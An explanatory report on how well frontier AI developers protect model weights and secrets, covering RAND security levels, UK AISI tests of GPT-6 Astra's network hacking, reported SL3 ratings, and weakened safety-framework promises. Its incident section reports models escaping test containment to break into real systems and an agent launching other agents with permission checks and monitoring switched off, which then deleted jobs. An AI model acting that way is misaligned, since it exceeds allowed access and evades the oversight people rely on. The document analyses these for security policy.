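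These secrets are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some are short enough to leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so limiting how much data can leave a building does little to protect them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' central principle is compartmentalization, or dividing up information so that few people know a whole method. The experts they consulted rated threats that work through people as highly feasible even for the weakest category of attacker. The top two levels include shielded facilities, government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. These measures are likely to disrupt research even more than strict protection of weights does.

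A company that wants to protect its secret methods must also protect its weights, because the weights can reveal some of those methods. It may still reasonably aim for different levels, such as SL4 for the weights and SL2 for the methods, if it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights. A leader who warns about misuse has good reason to put the weights first, because a stolen model can be used almost at once, but one who warns that a rival state will catch up should worry at least as much about the methods.

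### AI makes attacks cheaper

RAND's feasibility scores describe 2024, and RAND warned that some could change substantially. AI is now good enough at hacking to change them. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

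AISI meant its Zero Energy range to be difficult. It spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra's medians over its 11 completed runs were 42.6 hours and $429. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

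Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the conditions favored the attacker, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the simulation had no security team watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company. But a stolen model could realistically be run without safeguards too, so the test gives some idea of what a thief could do with a copy of GPT-6.2 Astra.

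Zero Energy was a simulated company network, so the result doesn't show how the model would do against a frontier developer's most protected systems. It also tested only hacking, while many of RAND's attack vectors involve buildings, suppliers or employees. The clearest lesson is that persistence no longer takes a large staff, since 100 attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra would use about $17,000 of computing at the median cost. A criminal group with such a model might manage some operations that only a state could have carried out in 2024. A company that kept the same defenses would then be less secure relative to its attackers.

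Other tests suggest that the hardest attacks were still difficult. Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report, had models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" class. Those results don't cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

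Attackers have begun to use AI. In September 2026 an NCSC official warned that AI would help attackers more than defenders, though observers had not yet seen attacks increase as sharply as software fixes (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By late November the NCSC was reporting a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Those attacks exploited familiar weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*), so they were faster and cheaper but not more ingenious. They increase the risk to a company with gaps at SL1 or SL2, but they are weak evidence about whether AI can yet beat SL4 defenses.

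Attackers may not have to steal a model to get one with these skills. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that future open-weight models might not keep up with the latest jumps in ability. If they do, attackers could have a model with hacking abilities like GPT-6.2 Astra's by the middle of 2027, well before anyone expects a data center built to the SL5 standard.

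Developers also have an advantage, because they can use their best models on their own systems before anyone else gets access to those models. AISI did something similar when it had frontier models search its research platform for configuration errors. But if a model finds a flaw in a data center's design, replacing the building still takes just as long.

### Limits of the scale

The levels are ordinal, so they rank security without measuring the distance between levels. The step from SL4 to SL5 may cost many times more than the step from SL1 to SL2, and the scale doesn't show how many times more secure SL4 is than SL2. It would therefore make little sense to average several companies' ratings or to treat a company at SL3 as three-fifths of the way to the top.

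A rating also hides a lot of variation because it depends on the weakest part of the system. A developer might have excellent guards and specialized hardware but leave another copy of the weights on a less secure server. A thief could take that copy, so the developer would deserve a low rating despite its spending. A low rating is therefore good evidence that the weights are at risk, but weaker evidence that the developer's leaders haven't tried to protect them.

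RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so companies cannot be certified against them. It also says that judging which real systems meet the requirements is challenging and even controversial. A company could adopt every measure on the SL4 list and still be open to an attack nobody had considered, or skip some and get the same protection by different means. An assessor therefore has to judge whether a system would stop a determined intelligence service, as well as check which measures are in place.

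The scale also doesn't specify which level a given model needs. Nevo and colleagues say this depends on the model's abilities, whether those abilities threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether similar ones are already available elsewhere. SL2 could be ample for a model whose nearest equivalent is free to download, while SL4 could be too little for one that would give a government a decisive military advantage. To use a company's rating against its leader, a critic has to show what level the leader's own warnings would require.

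## How well the leading developers protect their weights now

The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had been rated at or just below SL3. According to Faisal, the newspaper learned of the ratings from two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen went slightly further on the record, saying that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that "we have been warning about this for years." Reuters could not independently verify the story.

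Anthropic's objection that RAND had no access to its internal systems is fair, but it doesn't show that the rating is too low. A security level depends on the weakest part of a system, so an outsider who learns of one serious gap, perhaps from former staff, has decent grounds for saying that a company is no higher than SL3. The outsider has much weaker grounds for saying that the company is as high as SL3, since there could be other gaps they don't know about. Anthropic may have safeguards the reviewers didn't know about that make up for whatever they found, or it may equally have unknown flaws that mean the rating is too high.

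### What Anthropic concedes

Anthropic calls its security standard for its more dangerous models AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is separate from RAND's SL3. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that ASL-3 protects against non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, but not against sophisticated insiders, or states that can chain together software flaws nobody else has discovered. The company wrote that defending against those "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved."

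Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* kept both groups "out of scope," according to Faisal. In the report, the company conceded that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it had released more than a year earlier. It said that no frontier developer meets that bar.

These statements settle the most important part of the dispute for Anthropic. The company says it can't reliably stop capable state attackers, and it had little to gain from saying so if it wasn't true. Readers can therefore conclude that Anthropic is below SL4 without trusting an anonymous source or an outside reviewer.

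The February report also gives some support to Rosen's stronger claim. Anthropic defined a "sophisticated insider" as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. That would seem to include ordinary engineers as well as trained spies. SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, so a company that leaves these employees out of scope probably falls short of it in at least that respect. The comparison isn't exact, because the two standards classify insiders differently and Anthropic does have some controls that would hinder a dishonest employee.

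Both risk reports list the same ten controls. A hacker who tricks an Anthropic engineer into revealing a password still needs the engineer's physical security key and a company-approved device. A stolen login session won't work from outside approved networks, and the most powerful accounts require a fresh login every hour. If the hacker takes over the engineer's laptop instead, the laptop should block any software that Anthropic hasn't approved in advance. A second employee has to approve any request for access to the weights. Other controls prevent anyone from saving the weights to storage outside the company's control, limit outgoing traffic to slow down copying, and monitor for suspicious activity.

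That should stop most criminals, but an intelligence service could get around much of it. It might know of a flaw in an approved program, or recruit an employee who already has a valid key, an approved laptop and colleagues who will sign off on a request. RAND's SL4 also calls for output limits built into hardware. Anthropic described its limits as network-level, so an intruder who gained control of the network might be able to relax them.

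Outsiders can't tell how well the ten controls work in practice. A security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without saying which. In February it marked a redaction on only one, the rule about second approvals. The increase could mean that Anthropic found more weaknesses, or just that it became more open about having them.

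The blogger also relays three reasons Anthropic expects protecting its weights to get harder. The company is adding computing power from providers whose security varies. Models are improving faster than defenses, which helps attackers. And as the company makes distillation and anonymous use more difficult, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. Because Anthropic published this forecast, its leaders can't later claim that the gap surprised them.

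The August report also disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that is somewhat stronger than anything Anthropic sells. Staff use it "heavily" for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Because customers can't use Model 2, a rival can't distill it in the usual way and would have to steal it. The commentator Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that its theft would be extremely bad and that leaving states out of scope was "no good." Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, so keeping this one private is not itself a sign of alarm.

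Spies may also want the models' discoveries. On December 2 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, Faisal reports. A thief might get such a discovery from a document or message without access to the weights, and a stolen model might help reproduce it.

### The other developers, and the missing budgets

There is less evidence about OpenAI. It consists of the reported reviews, Rosen's statement and Anthropic's remark that no frontier developer can stop states from stealing its weights. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, presumably can't inspect its systems, and looks better if every developer has the same weakness. Still, people move between these companies and know roughly how secure their former employers were, so the remark is probably more than a guess.

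The remark about the whole industry is even weaker evidence about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, because the reviews in the Financial Times story covered only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google has defended its other businesses against state hackers for well over a decade, and its AI models may well have benefited. But that experience doesn't show how many people can copy the weights of its Gemini models, or what would stop one of them from doing so. The levels reviewers gave OpenAI and Anthropic are not a sound basis for rating the other three companies.

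Neuberger's complaint was about money, but Faisal's account of it gives no figures for either company, and Anthropic's list of controls doesn't include costs. According to Faisal, Anthropic said in August that it was investing heavily to meet the bar, which could mean $50 million a year or $5 billion. The critics accuse the companies of investing too little, but their evidence is mostly about how secure the companies are.

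Even a total security budget would be hard to interpret, because much of it would go to protecting customer data and preventing fraud, as at any large software company. A more useful figure would cover the measures that make sense mainly against states, such as isolated storage for the weights and custom hardware, plus the research time lost to security, which doesn't appear in a security department's accounts.

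### The lapses of 2026

Several security failures other than weight theft became public in 2026. Someone who uses a model without authorization only sends requests to the developer's servers and receives answers. The developer can cut off that access, which it cannot do with a stolen copy, and may have a record of what the person asked.

The case that came closest to the most dangerous models involved unauthorized use. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this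 access was available for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions about biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

The security blogger notes that the contractors got no weights or customer data, and that their access ran through the vendors' environment instead of Anthropic's main service, so the incident doesn't show that the ten controls around the weights failed. But people with no special resources could use one of the company's most sensitive models without permission for days or weeks, which gave them some of what they would have gained by stealing the weights. Mowshowitz thought it unlikely that anyone had used the access for biological weapons, and worried more that someone might have used it for distillation.

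The same platforms had a much longer lapse. According to the blogger, Anthropic handled all traffic from its human feedback vendors without the blocking biological filters from May 2025 to April 2026, affecting roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. When Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept, it found no evidence of concerning misuse. The lapse did not directly involve weights, but its explanation is relevant to security in general. The Next Web quotes Anthropic's admission that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface," and a state attacker will look for systems that defenders have overlooked in this way.

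In other failures, models got out of the environments meant to contain them. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models, running without cyber safeguards for a test, broke into real computer systems. A mistake in another company's test environment had given them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls the incidents "a failure of operational security" as well as a problem with the models' behavior. Nobody stole anything from Anthropic, but a company that wants to contain its weights has to know where the containment has gaps, and Mowshowitz counts 141,006 test runs with unintended internet access.

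*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off and without the usual monitoring of AI activity. People at Anthropic found out when one of these agents deleted a large number of other jobs, apparently by accident. The company says it has since added controls that would very likely have prevented this, but that its monitoring of AI use still doesn't cover every employee or all activity on such clusters. Its separate security monitoring may well be more complete.

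OpenAI's best-known security lapse of the autumn was a break-in by researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, who used Anthropic's Claude to get in, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026) describes the effort as part of a bug-hunting program. Companies run such programs to find flaws before attackers do, so the break-in is partly a sign of good practice. It is still worrying, because if three people with a commercial AI model can get into part of OpenAI, an intelligence service presumably can too. It might or might not be able to reach the weights from there, since a sensible company keeps them behind further barriers.

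*AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in October red teamers, who attack systems to test them, reached Anthropic's Slack workspace through flaws in third-party products. Mowshowitz calls it the scariest of the recent hacks and notes that OpenAI also relies heavily on Slack. A chat channel would not hold a multi-terabyte file of weights, but it may well hold algorithmic secrets, the names of the people who can approve access to the weights, and perhaps some carelessly shared passwords. The hack is therefore stronger evidence about the protection of secrets than of weights, though a patient attacker could use those secrets to get closer to the weights.

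None of these cases is a confirmed theft of weights, and each has a fairly innocent explanation. The way Anthropic discovered its own failures is more worrying. An outsider reported the contractors, and Anthropic noticed the unmonitored agents because they deleted things. According to Mowshowitz, it noticed the open internet access only during a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. Slowing a thief down helps only if somebody notices in time, and the contractors' route into Anthropic's models was open for several weeks before the tip arrived. Anthropic surely watches its weights more closely than its vendors' platforms, but outsiders don't know how much more closely.

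The list of incidents is also a poor basis for comparing companies, because much of it comes from Anthropic's own disclosures, and a developer that published nothing would have fewer entries. Mowshowitz found some of the disclosures alarming but was glad to have them, and considered the August report a moderately positive sign overall.

### Who could check

Outsiders who want to verify a developer's security mostly have to rely on the developer. Anthropic writes its own risk reports and decides what to redact. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July includes a procedure for external review, with rules on how reviewers are chosen and what access they get. But Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the power to request an external review of the August report and had not used it.

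Much of the secrecy is reasonable. If Anthropic revealed which six controls have known weaknesses, it would save attackers a lot of work. As the blogger explains, Anthropic also left details of the flaws in its monitoring of AI agents out of the public version, partly so that a future model couldn't learn about them from its training data.

That doesn't justify keeping everything secret. A company could publish how much it spends each year on protecting its weights against states without helping anyone break in. It could also say roughly how many people are able to copy the weights, when an outside team last tried to steal them, and whether the team succeeded. An attacker would learn something from whether the team succeeded, but the company could wait to publish that until it had fixed the problem.

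For the rest, the obvious solution is to let a trusted outsider inspect the defenses and report only the conclusions. Anthropic has done this on a small scale. In early 2026, a staff member from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has fixed. The exercise didn't cover the protection of the weights, but it shows that a developer can give an outsider this kind of access without publishing its defenses.

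*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels for grading such checks. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods designed to work even if the company tries to deceive them. RAND's security levels describe how hard the weights are to steal, while assurance levels describe how much confidence an outsider should have in what a company says about its security. A developer could therefore have excellent security without any outside assurance, or a thorough audit confirming that it is only at SL2.

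Passing an audit is stronger evidence of security when the audit is more demanding. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the companies claiming to be at SL4 really are, and that those companies always pass an audit. If a quick audit exposes 30% of the false claims, a company that passes has about a 59% chance of really being at SL4. If a deeper audit exposes 90% of them, the chance rises to about 91%. With no audit, it stays at 50%. Anyone trying to decide between the December reviews and Anthropic's reply on whether the company fully meets SL3 is in roughly that last position.

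An audit could also produce better evidence about leaders' beliefs, because auditors could look at budgets and construction plans as well as current defenses. A company that agreed in advance to publish the results would risk embarrassment, so the agreement would itself be evidence of those beliefs. But an auditing firm that knew several developers' weak points would be a very attractive target for spies, so its auditors would need to work on the companies' premises and leave their notes there.

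## What developers have promised about security, and how the promises changed

Outsiders can rarely inspect a developer's defenses, but they can read what it has promised to build. Most of these promises are in safety frameworks, and a complete framework has three parts. The first is a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. The second is the protection that the weights need once a model crosses that threshold. The third is what the company will do if the model is ready before the protection is, usually pausing development or holding back the release. Without the third part, the company can miss its own security standard and still continue developing or releasing the model.

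A company can promise stronger security long before it has to provide it. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, but none of its models triggered the stronger protections until May 2025. During those 20 months, the promise helped the company by reassuring customers and legislators, whether or not its leaders believed the danger was real.

Some invented figures illustrate how much the timing matters. Suppose 90% of leaders who believe the warnings would make a security promise, as would 70% of those who don't. An observer who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a leader believes the warnings should raise that estimate to only about 56% after seeing the promise. Suppose also that, when the promised measures must be put in place, half of the believers who made the promise keep it, but only a tenth of the disbelievers do. The observer's estimate should then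 rise to about 87% if the company keeps the promise and fall to about 42% if it doesn't.

The promises were also conditional. In its 2025 framework, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. It would then admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. OpenAI allowed itself a similar option, provided that it announced the change and stayed more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether others did. A conditional promise is easier to make, so observers learn less from it, and a company that invokes the condition hasn't strictly broken its word.

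### Anthropic's levels and the insiders it left out

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched levels of capability with the safeguards they required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI, the company committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. For ASL-3, the 2023 version of the policy called for security that non-state attackers were unlikely to beat and that states could beat only at significant expense.

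In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote the policy to specify outcomes instead of particular controls. It also published a non-binding list of security measures it planned for ASL-3, including fake model weights as bait for intruders, sweeps of its premises for surveillance devices, and tools that let researchers work without direct access to the weights. The ten controls in its 2026 risk reports don't include the bait or the sweeps, but the reports list only "notable" controls, so the company may well use both.

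Anthropic promised to protect the weights from states at the next level, ASL-4, but left the details for later. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it was building models at the level below. Anthropic explained in its changelog that capabilities don't naturally come in discrete levels. That is a reasonable lesson from experience, but the promise about states was left without a fixed trigger or a list of requirements.

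The most disputed change came on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people it was meant to stop, roughly meaning employees working for a capable intelligence service. In a footnote, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. It defines "sophisticated insiders" broadly enough to include a good part of its technical staff.

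Anthropic argued that insider theft adds little to the dangers that ASL-3 addresses. For biological and similar weapons, the company worried about many people using a model without safeguards. It thought they were more likely to do so through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets around a model's safeguards) than through theft, and that the relatively few employees able to steal the weights didn't change the risk much. For models that speed up AI research, it worried mainly about a model sabotaging work inside the company, which can happen without theft.

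The argument about jailbreaks is sound but incomplete, because a thief who publishes the weights could give many people access to the model. Excluding insiders also weakens protection against outsiders, since a hacker who takes over an engineer's account starts with the engineer's access. If Anthropic had concluded in 2024 that insiders didn't matter at this level, it could have narrowed the standard when it revised the policy that October. Instead it narrowed the standard days before having to meet it, probably because it had found the standard hard to meet.

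### Habryka's charge

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably violating even the narrower standard. In his post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, he pointed out that Anthropic runs its models in data centers belonging to other companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the weights can be no more secure than those data centers. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and Habryka took that to include teams at the companies hosting the weights. He thought Anthropic was unlikely to withstand those teams, since the host companies' executives control the buildings and the machines.

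Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, left a note on the post, but Habryka wasn't sure what to make of the note. A longer exchange followed with Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, much of it about what "sophisticated insider" means. If the term covers everyone with access to machines that process the weights, many people at Amazon or Google are sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic never promised to stop them. Karnofsky had understood the term to mean people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and said he didn't know why the policy was worded differently.

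His reading narrows the exclusion, which makes the promise harder to keep. It means Anthropic has promised to stop a data center manager who has no authorized access. Karnofsky believed Anthropic could do this, but added that the judgment wasn't his to make and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought this reading put Anthropic back in violation, and he was about 75% confident that a neutral judge would prefer his own interpretation of the wording.

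They also disagreed about what someone with physical access to the machine can do. Another commenter pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, which Amazon says gives its staff no way to reach customers' data. The security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine that claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of breaking into it. He added that Anthropic had published a paper on what data centers would need to resist physical attack, which suggests that it didn't think they could do so yet.

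Habryka didn't prove a violation. Nobody in the exchange had tested the data centers, and cloud companies would lose a great deal if customers caught them stealing. But the dispute showed that a well-informed employee and a careful outsider could read the promise's central term in incompatible ways. Three months later, Anthropic used the same definition again in its February 2026 risk report. It is hard to show that a company has broken a promise this unclear, so outsiders learn less about what the company believes from seeing the promise kept.

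### Version 3: what Anthropic will do alone

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. In the 2025 text, Anthropic had called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. In version 3, it separated what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and wrote that it could not commit to the latter unilaterally. The table gives the parts about weights as worded in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026.

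| Capability threshold | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replacing scarce experts in the development of new chemical or biological weapons | At least ASL-3, applied to more uses | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
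| Automating AI research, or dramatically speeding it up | Research projects on extreme security, and comprehensive logs of AI development that AI checks for threats | Security roughly at SL4, plus controls on every insider up to the chief executive |

The columns differ most in the bottom row. Anthropic recommends that a developer whose model can automate AI research be able to argue strongly that no group, even one backed by a top-tier state, would become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. Anthropic itself promises research and monitoring. Even the recommendation may be too weak, since states would surely make stealing such a model a top priority, and only SL5 is meant to protect against theft attempts of that kind.

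Anthropic gave a collective action problem as its reason. If one developer paused to build defenses while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its influence. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Some of Anthropic's firmer commitments depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a highly capable model, it promises to delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor close to developing such a model can make that case, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary. Mowshowitz, who called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments," points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the list omits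 the most likely case, a close rival with weaker safeguards. In that case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

Later revisions strengthened some commitments and loosened others. An April revision gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. In July, Anthropic clarified that it would count AI research as dramatically accelerated if the overall pace of progress had doubled or was about to. If progress used to multiply effective computing power by 9 each year, doubling the pace would mean multiplying it by 81 each year. The threshold isn't met if AI is doing an enormous amount of the research but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress have slowed, though the slowdown wouldn't make the model any less useful to a thief. The company would still count the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists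 and engineers at a competitive cost.

### The dates on Anthropic's roadmap

Version 3 moved most of the concrete security plans into a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic grades itself on the roadmap's contents, but describes them as public goals, not hard commitments. One set of goals concerned "moonshot" research into stopping the world's best-resourced attackers, including a small-scale trial of working on the kind of isolated networks that RAND's upper levels require.

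Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, which records that trial, is more informative than the policy. In April 2026 the company planned to finish a list of the necessary components, with preliminary costs and timelines, by May 15. On May 5 it moved the deadline to September 30 to put the resources into more ordinary improvements. It also reported that early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed." In October it said it had broadly achieved the goal. It had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, had begun using some of the listed controls in production, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on the matching physical security because it had given priority to other work.

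Anthropic would have had little reason to run this trial if it didn't care about the threat from states. The postponement is only weak evidence against the company, because it makes sense to fix ordinary gaps first when security depends on the weakest part. But on Anthropic's own schedule, the model that most needs protecting could arrive months before the protection. The company considers it plausible that its systems could automate research in strategically important fields as soon as early 2027. It aims to complete a "strong majority" of the improvements in its main program for hardening its systems against theft by July 1, 2027, and that program isn't among the goals it expects to have met by the time research is automated.

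### OpenAI and the Critical level

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two main thresholds, High and Critical. The April 2025 version set a security standard for High models and promised one for Critical models later. OpenAI was to halt further development of any model that reached Critical until it had specified safeguards and security controls for that level. On paper, this was as strong as anything Anthropic had promised. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules, so the 2025 wording may no longer bind the company.

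A model reaches the Critical level for cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI has assigned this level to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. In AISI's view, its Zero Energy test supports the rating.

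OpenAI described its controls in a November 2026 paper, *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment for gaps. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These controls followed an incident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet, which led OpenAI to pause the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

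Pausing frontier training for twelve days sets a company back in a race, so the pause is decent evidence that OpenAI's leaders take loss of control seriously. It is weaker evidence that they take theft seriously. Cutting training off from the internet closes one route for a thief as well as for the model, but the power to halt a job wouldn't stop an engineer who already had a copy of the weights. If the reviewers who put OpenAI at or just below SL3 are right, the company has decided in practice that it can sell a Critical model before securing the weights against states. That is difficult to reconcile with rating the model Critical, since a thief with a copy would have the hacking abilities that earned the rating.

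### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Of the five developers, only Google DeepMind assigns a RAND level to each threshold in its framework. The September 2025 version recommends SL2 for models that could substantially help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or manipulate people on a large scale. It recommends SL3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI development and SL4 for one that can fully automate it.

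These levels make the promise easy to check in principle, but they are lower than the warnings would suggest. RAND's SL2 isn't meant to stop insiders or organized cybercriminals, and someone who thought a stolen model could lead to a pandemic would presumably want to stop more than opportunists. Google may protect its weights much better than its framework recommends, since it has its own reasons to keep criminals out. But Google DeepMind repeatedly calls the measures recommendations, so it could also fall short of them without breaking a promise.

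Meta's February 2025 framework called for halting development of a model that reached its highest risk level, restricting access to a few experts, and protecting the model against theft as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable." That last condition allowed Meta to forgo good security if it decided the cost was too high. xAI's framework of the same year set a clear but unambitious goal of security sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its models. The goal did not cover theft by states.

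### Were the companies planning to secure the weights that matter?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI developers' safety policies, compared the plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025 and judged that they amounted to SL3 or SL4 at most for very powerful models. If a model that greatly accelerated AI research could be stolen immediately, its developer couldn't slow down for safety without the thief overtaking it. He didn't think the companies needed SL5 yet, but he objected that they didn't seem to be preparing for it, since the preparation takes a couple of years.

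He also thought it would be hard to hold companies to their published standards. OpenAI didn't say which attackers its High standard was meant to stop, and its contents sounded to him like SL2 or slightly better. Anthropic had said that ASL-4 would keep out states but gave no plan, which he thought amounted to asking for trust. He expected companies to abandon costly security measures when they came due, and noted that all three policies openly allowed this.

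The later texts support his view of the promises. None of the three companies has committed to SL5. Anthropic has withdrawn its promise of protection against states and now recommends SL4 for the industry, including itself. But he had also asked companies to say what security would be appropriate if they had no competitors, to admit when they fell short of it, and to call for coordination. Version 3 does roughly that. The network trial is also the kind of preparation he found missing, though it started late and on a small scale.

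### When the law requires it

Some of this conduct is no longer voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized copying or modification by insiders or outsiders, but the law sets no minimum level of security. A company that violates its framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, a small fraction of the cost of a hardened data center.

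The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. Companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. This duty doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

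A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary will still obey the law, so meeting these duties is almost no evidence that a company believes its models are dangerous. Security beyond them is stronger evidence. Neither text requires protection against capable states, so companies can still show what they believe by whether they provide it.

Legal duties can also weaken voluntary promises. Once a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, its lawyers will want the framework to promise less. Mowshowitz wondered whether SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act were why Anthropic now writes about goals. The timing fits, since version 3 came out less than two months after SB 53 took effect. However, Anthropic says it handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate documents, which would leave the policy itself less exposed to legal penalties.

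### Reading a weakened promise

A company might weaken a security promise because it now thinks the danger is smaller, because it has learned how hard the promise is to keep, or because its rivals' behavior has changed what keeping it would achieve. Only the first reason would mean that its leaders believe less strongly that their models are dangerous.

Anthropic justified the May 2025 exclusion by claiming that theft by insiders posed little danger at that level. The timing suggests that cost mattered too. The company justified version 3 by citing its rivals, but by its own account the situation it feared had not arisen. A lower estimate of the danger is the least plausible explanation of version 3, because in the same months Anthropic was predicting that AI might soon automate research and asking for industry-wide security that it couldn't provide itself. That leaves cost, which was harder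 to bear if competitors wouldn't pay it. The doubts about isolated networks that Anthropic reported ten weeks later also support this explanation.

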